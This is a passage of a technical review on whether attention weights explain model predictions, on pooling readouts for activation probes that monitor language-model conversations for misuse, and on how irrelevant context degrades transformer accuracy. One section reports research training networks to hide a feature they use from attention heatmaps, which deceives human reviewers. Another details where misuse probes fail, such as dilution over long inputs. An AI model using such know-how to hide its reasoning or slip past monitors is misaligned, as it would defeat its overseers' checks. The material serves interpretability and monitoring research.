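In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both, mainly on BiLSTMs.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other rankings of the words, one based on gradients and one on how much the output changed when they deleted each word. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb it was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For a network without recurrence, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65, which suggests that recurrence causes much of the mismatch. They acknowledge that the order of many unimportant words adds noise to the measure, and that gradients and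 deletion are not a ground truth either.

Next they kept a trained network's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, most of the weight could move from "waste" to "was" with almost no change in the output.

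Positive cases of diabetes in hospital notes were an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes identify the disease almost by themselves. Their experiments show that the weights in a BiLSTM classifier's heatmap are often only one of many sets that would have produced the same prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained network had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text, and with 179 words in an average review and a single output to match, finding an alternative is easy. Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the networks needed attention at all. They trained the same BiLSTM with mean pooling and compared F1 scores:

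| Task | Average words | Mean pooling | Attention | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 1,858 | 70.6% | 77.5% | +6.9 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 2,188 | 89.9% | 93.8% | +3.9 |
| IMDb reviews | 179 | 87.9% | 90.2% | +2.3 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 82.2% | 83.1% | +0.9 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 115 | 93.4% | 94.2% | +0.8 |
| World or business news | 36 | 96.0% | 96.4% | +0.4 |

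This is some of the better evidence that learned weights help on long inputs with little relevant content. The encoder is the same in both columns, the largest gains are on the two longest sets of documents, and the task with the largest gain is the one where changing the weights altered the predictions. But the diabetes test set has only 319 positive cases, and the tasks differ in more than length. For the two news and sports tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that it makes little sense to ask what the weights explain, because the network classifies almost as well without them.

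They then took the weights from the trained BiLSTM and used them in a simple network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, this network reached an F1 of 75.3% with the BiLSTM's weights, 69.9% with weights it learned itself and 40.4% with equal weights. The ranking was the same on the other three tasks. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain useful information about individual words. But some of the gain could come from a code like the one Bai and colleagues found, because the BiLSTM processed the whole document before setting the weights.

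Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On IMDb, the difference reached 0.62 with no loss of F1. On the diabetes notes, F1 did not fall at a difference of 0.41, but it fell from 77.5% to 69.0% at 0.65. When they put weights from such networks into the word-by-word model, it did much worse on three of the four tasks.

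Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a single BiLSTM can learn quite different attention weights and classify equally well. They reply that an explanation can be plausible and useful without being the only one. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that a large difference in weights can't show whether the second network has found a deceptive explanation or another valid one. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the result for BiLSTM classifiers but could not get clearly different weights for question answering or inference.

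### Can a network use a word it gives no weight?

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to hide what they use. They chose a set of words $I$ and added a penalty to the loss that grows with the total weight on those words:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big)$$

In one task, models identified the gender of the person in a Wikipedia biography, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. A BiLSTM with attention reached 100% accuracy, compared with 63.3% without the pronouns, and put 96.8% of its attention weight on them. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, their share of the weight fell below a millionth of a percent, but accuracy stayed at 100%.

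Pruthi and colleagues then set the remaining weight on the pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, while a network without recurrence dropped to about 50%. The BiLSTM must have copied the gender into the states of neighbouring words. Low weight on a word, including a distractor, therefore doesn't prove that the word had no effect on a BiLSTM's prediction.

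The deception also worked on people. A second BiLSTM used gender to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. Three graduate students saw heatmaps from the ordinary version and judged that gender had influenced 66% of its predictions. When they saw heatmaps from the penalized version, they judged that gender had influenced none of its predictions, although this version was about as accurate and still used gender.

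The trick failed in the experiment closest to this report's subject. Each input was a sentence from a film review followed by a sentence from Wikipedia. The ordinary BiLSTM put 77.7% of its attention weight on the review sentences, which made up 45.5% of the words, and labeled 76.9% of the inputs correctly. When the penalty pushed that weight below 0.1%, accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. So in this case the weight on the relevant sentence did reflect how the network reached its answers. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to classify accurately while keeping that weight low. Sentiment may also be harder to pass along than a pronoun because it depends on several words.

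Ordinary classifiers are not trained with such a penalty, so these experiments show that there can be a gap between attention weights and behaviour, but not how often it occurs. A similar gap also appears without the penalty. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it did not.

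### Breath and laughter in emotional speech

Leygue and colleagues also found that, on average, 15% of the frames in their podcast recordings held 80% of the attention weight, so a frame in this group had about 23 times the weight of a frame outside it. They conclude that emotional cues are concentrated in a few short stretches of speech.

They then compared how often each speech sound appeared in high-weight frames with how common it was overall. Stressed vowels were over-represented, and a marker for "spoken noise", which they interpret as sounds such as breathing and laughter, was exceptionally so.

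Whether these sounds are noise depends on the task. A laugh is a distractor for a system that transcribes speech, but it may be the best evidence in the clip for one that recognizes emotion, and a sharp breath may indicate fear or anger. But the marker doesn't distinguish a laugh from a cough, and some alignment programs also use it for words missing from their dictionary. The network may have found real emotional cues or something about how certain speakers were recorded.

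The correlation between weight and loudness was only 0.20, so the network doesn't simply favour loud frames, but the weights can't establish that the frames it favours express emotion. The encoder was a transformer, so the vector at a laugh can also contain information about the words before and after it. Leygue and colleagues did not remove the sounds to see whether the predictions changed.

### Replacing the supposed distractor

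A better test changes the input itself. The experimenter replaces the supposed distractor, runs the whole network again and measures how far the prediction moves. Setting its attention weights to zero is not enough, as the pronoun experiment showed, because other states may already contain its effect. With $R$ different replacements, the average change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left| \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_r) \right|$$

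where $x$ is the original input, $x_r$ is the input with the $r$th replacement and $y$ is the label the network first predicted. The absolute value prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling. Replacing a passage that clearly matters, such as the reviewer's verdict, gives a scale for judging whether $\Delta$ is small. Maini and colleagues' test of word importance worked in a similar way, with a marker for unknown words as the replacement.

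Replacement text should be as long as the original, because deleting text moves the remaining evidence closer to the end and changes how softmax spreads the weights. It should also look natural, since zeros or unknown-word markers can themselves disturb the hidden state.

A large $\Delta$ shows that the network uses the passage, but the experimenter needs the correct labels to tell whether the passage helps it classify correctly. For example, if the emotion classifier becomes less accurate when laughter is replaced with quiet background sound from the same recording, the laughter was useful evidence, whereas a rise in accuracy means it was misleading.

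A small $\Delta$ is evidence only about the replacements tested. A film classifier may give the same answer when the reviewer describes a different car park, but change its answer when the reviewer calls the car park dreadful. Some replacements should therefore resemble evidence for the wrong label, as Jia and Liang's sentences did.

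## Which readout works for classifiers that scan a language model's activations?

The best readout for an activation probe depends on where the evidence lies in the text and whether the probe was trained on inputs as long as those it scans. If it was trained only on short prompts and must detect a brief harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens, taking the highest score from any short window works far better than mean or attention pooling. If a short text ends with the relevant passage, reading the last token alone can be enough.

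An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes these vectors anyway, so a probe adds little computation. Companies use probes to check conversations for misuse. Most probes are not recurrent, but they still have to reduce a long series of vectors to one score, and a transcript of many thousands of tokens may contain only a few harmful ones.

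### Short training prompts and million-token inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,175 training examples included no long inputs, and the attacks among them had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers combined requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository. Even a 10,000-token request makes up only about 1% of a 900,000-token prompt.

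The simplest readout tested is the mean of the token scores $w^\top x_t$, where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $w$ is a learned vector.

The attention, MultiMax and rolling-window probes first pass each activation through a small network, which gives a vector $y_t$. They have several heads, each with its own value vector $v_h$, and $v_h^\top y_t$ measures how strongly head $h$ treats the token as evidence of an attack. Attention pooling averages these values with softmax weights from a learned query $q_h$, then adds up the heads. MultiMax takes each head's highest value instead:

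$$\text{attention:}\;\; \sum_h \frac{\sum_t e^{q_h^\top y_t}\, v_h^\top y_t}{\sum_t e^{q_h^\top y_t}} \qquad\qquad \text{MultiMax:}\;\; \sum_h \max_t\, v_h^\top y_t$$

The rolling-window readout computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the largest. For one head, this is

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

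It builds on a readout that takes the largest plain average over any window, from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025).

Another readout keeps a running average of the token scores $s_t$, with $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, and outputs the highest value of $m_t$. This is a recurrent network with one number as its state and a forget gate fixed at 0.5.

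| Readout | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Running average, then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

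The mean probe fails on long attacks because of the dilution described earlier. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score +5 and those of ordinary code score −5. If the request makes up 1% of the input, the mean is −4.9, almost the same as the −5 for code alone.

The decision threshold made this worse because Kramár and colleagues set it on short prompts and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A lower threshold might catch some long attacks, but in this example it could help only if the average score of harmless code varies by much less than 0.1 between prompts. The published error rates don't show how many attacks a new threshold would catch.

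Softmax attention has a similar problem because its weights spread out on longer inputs. For a request to keep the same total weight at 900,000 tokens as at 10,000, the gap between its scores and those of the code must grow by about 4.5. Training on short prompts does not require the probe to learn such a gap.

Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe trained on short prompts flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed nearly nine in ten of the long attacks. This contradicts their statement that softmax attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it raises too many false alarms. High false-alarm rates came from readouts that take a maximum over single tokens or over the fast running average.

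In another test, they trained a probe with attention pooling but ran it with MultiMax. It caught every long attack but also flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts. So training with attention had produced token values high enough to detect the attacks, but the weighted average over the whole input had hidden those high values.

### Why a maximum raises false alarms

A maximum over token scores avoids dilution because adding low-scoring tokens can't reduce it. But each added token could also score high by chance. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads fits this pattern: it flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of long ones.

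The rolling window reduces the problem by combining the values of nearby tokens. In a plain average of ten tokens, one outlier contributes only a tenth of its value, while ten harmful tokens in a row keep their full effect. Attention weights inside the window can weaken this protection, since an outlier whose attention score is 3 higher than those of its nine neighbours gets 69% of the weight. Longer prompts also contain more windows, so false alarms should still become more common with length, but more slowly.

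Attention pooling can overreact to a single word too. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. Their attention probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors until they removed the word "emergency". In another prompt, "jammer" had a high value, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

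### Longer training or a different readout?

The last row of the table shows that softmax attention can handle long inputs after training on them. Its error rates were close to those of the rolling-window probe, which had trained only on short prompts. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for the full set did not fit in the processors' memory.

The difference between these two probes is too small to rank them. The miss rates on long attacks are all consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, except the rate for the attention probe with long training, so that probe may have been tested on different prompts. The rolling-window probe missed seven of the 231.

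The rolling window has no clear advantage when training and test inputs come from the same source. Kramár and colleagues also ran their probes on public classification datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The median AUROC was 0.983 for attention and 0.979 for the rolling window.

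The mean probe is not a fully fair baseline. It reads the activations directly, without the small network that the attention probe uses. It also did much worse on the public datasets than a logistic regression from earlier work, with a median AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.95. Kramár and colleagues suspect that their training settings suited larger probes. These disadvantages may explain some of the mean probe's errors on short attacks, but not the rise in its miss rate from 13.69% to 99.13%.

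### A recurrent probe for agent transcripts

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a recurrent probe on transcripts of language models working as agents. Each transcript contains user requests, the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. The median transcript in the test set has about 19,000 tokens, and the longest has 221,000. Another language model divided each transcript into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless.

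The recurrent probe is a minGRU, a simplified GRU with the update

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The gate $g_t$ and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ depend only on the current input, unlike in an ordinary GRU. The probe has 349,697 weights. Judging by the layer sizes, about 95% of them are in the stage that compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and only about 16,600 are in the recurrence.

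Alfano and colleagues compared the minGRU with five other designs, all of which give a score after every token. The first scores each token from its own activation alone. Fixed-query attention averages over all tokens so far, using the same learned queries throughout. Global attention computes a new query from the current token, so what counts as relevant can change during the transcript. The fourth design is Mamba-2, a state-space model. The fifth combines attention to recent tokens with a minGRU memory of earlier ones.

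All the probes use a maximum as the final readout. A chunk's score is its highest token score, and the transcript's score is the highest chunk score, adjusted for whether the user or the model wrote the chunk. The probes differ in what information from earlier text each token's score retains.

The table gives AUROC over false-alarm rates of up to 10% only, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

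| Probe | Harmful chunks | Harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| minGRU | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.878 | 0.947 |
| Recent-token attention with minGRU memory | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Global attention | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Current token only | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 0.930 |

The standard errors are 0.005 to 0.008, so the top four are hard to separate on either measure. For chunks, it is clearer that memory helps if the probe can adapt it to the current token. The minGRU scores 0.049 above the probe without memory, despite having just over half as many weights. Fixed-query attention scores 0.049 below the probe without memory.

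Fixed-query attention probably does badly on chunks because it can't discard earlier content. Suppose a harmful request has a total softmax weight of 100 before normalization, and the rest of the transcript so far also has 100, so the request has half the weight. If the model then refuses in 20 tokens, each with a weight of 1, the request still has 45% of the weight afterwards, and the probe may flag the refusal as harmful. A minGRU can overwrite the old content by raising its gate, and global attention can give the request little weight when the current token belongs to a refusal.

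This weakness doesn't appear on short, isolated requests. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, fixed-query attention scored 0.873, the minGRU 0.867 and the probe without memory 0.866.

Fixed-query attention flagged 1.62% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some about a million tokens long, compared with 0.56% for the minGRU and 0.65% for the probe without memory. The thresholds were meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. So besides locating harm better than fixed-query attention, the minGRU raised fewer false alarms in these sessions.

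### How much do chunk labels explain?

All six probes were trained on chunk labels, so the labels can't explain the differences between them. But much of the minGRU's ability to locate harm comes from those labels. Alfano and colleagues trained two copies of the same minGRU, one with a label for each chunk and one with a single label for each transcript. On user requests, the copy trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 and the copy trained on transcript labels scored 0.641. On the model's own reasoning and actions, the scores were 0.863 and 0.614.

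The difference of about 0.26 on requests is more than twice the minGRU's lead over fixed-query attention in the main comparison, and about five times its lead over the probe without memory. With one label per transcript, the harmless chunks of a harmful transcript are also part of a positive example, so the label doesn't identify which part was harmful. Labeling each chunk also provides about twenty times as many labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of having more precise ones.

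The ranking of whole transcripts matters more for a classifier that gives each input one label, and the transcript labels did slightly better on that ranking (0.958 compared with 0.947). The same reversal appeared at two other learning rates. The minGRU's lead on whole transcripts was also small, at 0.011 over the probe without memory and 0.020 over fixed-query attention. Recurrence therefore helps little with detecting that a transcript contains harm, and considerably more with locating it.

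Alfano and colleagues varied the labels only for the minGRU, so it is unclear whether recurrence would still locate harm better if every probe had only transcript labels. The advantage depends on the amount of training data. The minGRU and the probe without memory performed about equally with 10,000 labelled chunks, but the minGRU improved more than the other probe as the training set grew to about a million.

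### When the last token is enough

For short texts, using only the last token's activation can beat pooling across tokens. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe that judges whether a described case complies with a written rule. The probe computes the average activation of compliant texts and of violating texts, then scores a new text by its position along the line between the two averages.

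With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, using only the last token's activations gave an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 areas of regulation. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.853, and max pooling gave 0.885. None of the texts exceeded 512 tokens, so truncation can't explain the difference. Averaging over only the response tokens gave 0.932, so most of the loss from averaging came from including the other tokens.

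The last token's activation can be enough because the language model has already done some of the pooling. Each token's activation can draw directly on every earlier token, even one 400 tokens back. The earlier activations reflect only part of the case, so averaging them with the last one can dilute the summary it already contains.

Probing the last token works only if the language model has gathered the relevant information there. Language models learn to predict the next token, so the last activation tends to reflect what is useful for continuing the text. After a description of a company's conduct, this probably includes whether the conduct was improper. When Sadhu and colleagues ended the text with the rule instead of the case, AUROC fell to 0.668. That is below the 0.714 that random directions averaged in their usual setup, where choosing the best layer inflates chance results.

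Long cases caused a separate problem, because a last-token readout can't use evidence that the language model never received. On a benchmark whose typical cases exceed the probe's input limit, AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing, while a method that used the full text did not fail in this way.

### Evidence at the end or throughout the text

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was to detect replies that agreed with a user's false claim. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words. Last-token probes did best, reaching an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions after training on other subjects, and mean-pooled probes did worst. On subjects seen in training, attention probes scored 0.974 and last-token probes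 0.976. In one example, the attention probe gave 38% of its weight to the token containing the answer.

The ranking changed for high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread across the text. On real conversations that differed from the training prompts, the best mean-pooled probe scored 0.774, attention 0.755 and the best last-token probe 0.687. McKenzie and colleagues also found that last-token probes did worse with a 70-billion-parameter model. Their best readouts were attention, mean pooling and an average weighted by the token scores, with only small differences between them. With little training data, mean pooling did best.

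Bajwa and Poesio left the markers that separate speakers' turns out of the average. These markers were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in one of their high-stakes training examples. They are easy to identify in advance, so excluding them reduces dilution without any learned weights.

### Learn the features before taking the maximum

Max pooling does better when the probe first learns what to look for in each token. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested this on hallucination detection, where a probe judges whether a language model's answer contains factual errors. They pass each activation $h_t$ through a learned layer, take the maximum of each resulting feature, and compute one score from the maxima:

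$$u_t = \max(0,\, W^\top h_t), \qquad v^{(j)} = \max_t u_t^{(j)}, \qquad \text{score} = w^\top v$$

Fujikawa and Sato found that max pooling beat mean pooling in all 12 combinations of three language models and four question sets, by an average of 0.015 to 0.021 AUROC for each model. When they pooled the raw activations and applied the learned layer afterwards, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of the 12. On one set of trivia questions, this change of order lowered max pooling's AUROC from 0.937 to 0.880, while mean pooling's rose only from 0.911 to 0.913.

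A coordinate of a raw activation may reflect many things unrelated to factual errors, so its largest value in the text may be a poor indicator of an error. The learned layer can create a feature that is zero on most tokens and positive on tokens that suggest an error. Max pooling of raw activations may have had a similar disadvantage in the compliance test.

The answers in these tests averaged 6 to 35 tokens. On the four question sets with the 8-billion-parameter model, a last-token probe scored about 0.02 below mean pooling on average. On longer answers, with a median of about 740 tokens, and an instruction-tuned version of that model, the last-token probe scored 0.623, compared with 0.759 for mean pooling and 0.783 for max pooling. The last token's activations evidently did not contain information about all the errors in a long answer, though the short-answer and long-answer tests also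 used different questions and labels.

With a 70-billion-parameter model, mean and max pooling tied at 0.739 on the long answers. The labelling rule may have favoured mean pooling, because an answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked names and other specific details lacked support. Max pooling can detect an error somewhere in the answer, but it is poorly suited to measuring what share of the answer is wrong.

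## Do models built entirely on self-attention still lose accuracy to irrelevant text?

Transformers still lose accuracy to irrelevant text, though the text's content usually matters more than its length. In tests from 2026, adding 10,000 tokens of nonsense words changed GPT-5.5's average score by less than one point on each of four benchmarks. Filling a 128,000-token input with passages on the question's own subject lowered another large model's score by 14 points. Researchers still disagree about whether length alone reduces accuracy, because the experiments that seemed to isolate its effect used very unusual inputs.

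A recurrent encoder with attention pooling selects once, at the end, from states the recurrence has already built, while a transformer selects in each of its dozens of layers, with a separate query for each position. A transformer doesn't pass information between distant steps through a fixed-size state, so it can access a word 10,000 tokens back as directly as the previous one. This removes the kind of forgetting described for recurrent networks. But softmax weights can still spread out on longer inputs, and a distractor that resembles evidence can still get a high score.

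### Early tests

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. For example, a problem about the price of apples might also mention the shopkeeper's age. Language models of the time became dramatically less accurate. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. Because one sentence adds little to a problem's length, the experiment tested the effect of irrelevant content rather than long input.

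Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, varied the input length instead. In one of their true-or-false tasks, the answer depended on two paragraphs, each stating a relation between two people, one of whom appeared in both. Accuracy fell as padding lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 3,000, which is still a modest length. The padding was itself irrelevant text, so the experiment increased length and distraction together.

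### Blanks and masks

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the filler separated the problem from its four answer options. They also used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and a task in which the model had to add three variables from a list of 50.

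The filler was essays, blank spaces or tokens masked so that the model could not attend to them. In a fourth version, the blank spaces came before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Essays | Blanks | Masked tokens | Blanks before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
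| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral 7B, sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |

Llama could still find the evidence, since it recited 97% of the MMLU problems word for word both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays. But its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0% with the filler. Mistral's results are harder to interpret because its recitation score also fell, by 28.9 points, at that length.

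Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. The published figures for Claude are hard to trust because the rows for two unrelated tasks are identical. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

### What does a loss under masking rule out?

A masked token gets no attention weight and adds nothing to the softmax denominator, so a loss under masking can't come from the filler's content, from noise it adds or from weight it takes away from the evidence. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy fell 21.1 points with masked tokens and 24.2 with visible essays, so distraction by the essays may explain little of that loss. On the sums, accuracy fell 50 points with masked tokens and 85 with essays, so distraction may explain more of the loss there. Subtracting one loss from the other gives only a rough estimate, though, because Llama did worse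 on GSM8K with masked tokens than with essays.

Masking still changes the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama and Mistral use rotary position encoding, which, as *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) explains, rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on relative distance:

$$s_{tj} = q_t^\top R_{t-j}\, k_j$$

Here $s_{tj}$ is the score that position $t$ gives to position $j$, $q_t$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors that attention compares, and $R_{t-j}$ is the rotation. Putting masked filler before the whole prompt would not change the distances between visible tokens, so the output would stay the same. The number of masked tokens is therefore harmless by itself, and the loss of accuracy must come from the gap they create in the middle of the problem.

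Du and colleagues conclude that length itself hurts accuracy, citing the version with blanks before the evidence, where no such gap exists. But the model can attend to those blanks, so they can take attention weight and change the states of later words. The experiment therefore removes the gap but reintroduces filler.

Their remedy works whichever cause is responsible. The model recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem from a new prompt that contains only the recitation. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

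### The same filler, left visible

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, added the missing control by leaving ordinary neutral filler visible at the same length. The task was to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and repeat its number. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered 96% to 99% of the questions correctly. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Both inputs were equally long, so the masking caused the drop in this test. Liu's explanation is that masking creates long gaps between positions, and the model was never trained on such gaps.

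Long runs of spaces also lower accuracy. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with the filler masked and 36.0% with the same length of spaces. The drop with spaces was 23.1 points, about 14 times the 1.6-point drop with neutral text.

This weakens the case that length alone explains the losses in the table above, but doesn't rule it out. Liu reproduced the masking loss on MMLU in two other models, with drops of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. Length may reduce accuracy when a model has to reason over the input, even if it doesn't when the model only has to find a number.

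### Which distractors still matter?

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held the input length fixed and changed only the filler. One passage contained the answer to a short factual question. The filler was a few repeated sentences about grass and sky, random Wikipedia passages, or related passages found by a keyword search for the question. A language model checked that the related passages did not contain the answer. The table shows accuracy at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts, while Natural Questions usually need only one.

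| Model and questions | Repeated sentences | Random passages | Related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 89.0% → 87.0% | 88.5% → 82.5% | 82.5% → 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 86.5% → 70.0% | 80.0% → 49.0% | 67.0% → 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, Natural Questions | 93.0% → 91.5% | 94.0% → 91.5% | 88.0% → 77.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, HotpotQA | 88.5% → 90.0% | 85.0% → 69.0% | 81.5% → 69.0% |

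Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. Qwen3-Next lost essentially no accuracy when given 128,000 tokens of repeated sentences, even on HotpotQA, but it lost 16 points there when given the same length of random passages. It is not a pure transformer because it replaces many of its attention layers with a form of recurrence. Llama 3.1 is a pure transformer, and on single-fact questions the types of added text rank in the same order of harm, with related passages by far the most harmful. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 lost 16.5 points even with repeated sentences, so for some models and tasks, adding neutral text also reduces accuracy.

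A few related passages do much of the damage. When they made up 10% of the filler, with repeated sentences for the rest, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens fell from 87.0% to 72.5%. Raising their share to 100% lowered it only to 62.0%. Gao and colleagues explain this with attention scores. In the parts of Llama that locate the relevant passage, a token from a related passage scored on average 5.83 higher than one from a repeated sentence, which gives it $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times the weight. If related passages make up a share $p$ of the filler, their share of the weight that goes to filler is

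$$\frac{340\,p}{340\,p + (1-p)}$$

which is 77% at $p = 0.01$ and 97% at $p = 0.1$. Removing half of the related passages therefore helps little. Sharpening the softmax at test time lowered Llama's accuracy, perhaps because the model had learned to work with the original weights.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, found a similar pattern in two small models. Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions when it was given only the relevant passage, and to 24.5% when 19 closely related passages were added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less related passages of the same length raised that share only to 30.5%.

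Accuracy falls much further when the distractor contradicts the evidence, partly because the text doesn't show which answer is correct. Liu's "competing" filler used the same sentence pattern as the evidence, sometimes giving the same noun a different numeric code. When inputs of up to 2,048 tokens contained at least one such contradiction, accuracy was 25% to 52% across five models. If a text gives two codes for the same noun and nothing marks one as correct, no reader could reliably score above 50%. When the other sentences gave codes only for other nouns, accuracy stayed at 97% or above.

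*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem. Accuracy was 67% when the context contained one identically worded competing entry and 33% when it contained two, close to the 50% and 33% expected from random choice. When the competing entry had a different label, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100%.

### Current models

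In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before the questions in four benchmarks. With reasoning switched off, average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

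Filler lowered accuracy on some questions and raised it on others, which the averages don't show. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with filler and 20 times without, and subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce. GPT-5.5 lost 10 points on the 10% of MMLU-Pro questions where accuracy fell most, GPT-5.4 lost 26 and Mistral Large 3 lost 47. Accuracy rose by similar amounts on other questions. Different models lost accuracy on different questions, so a developer can't simply list the vulnerable questions in advance.

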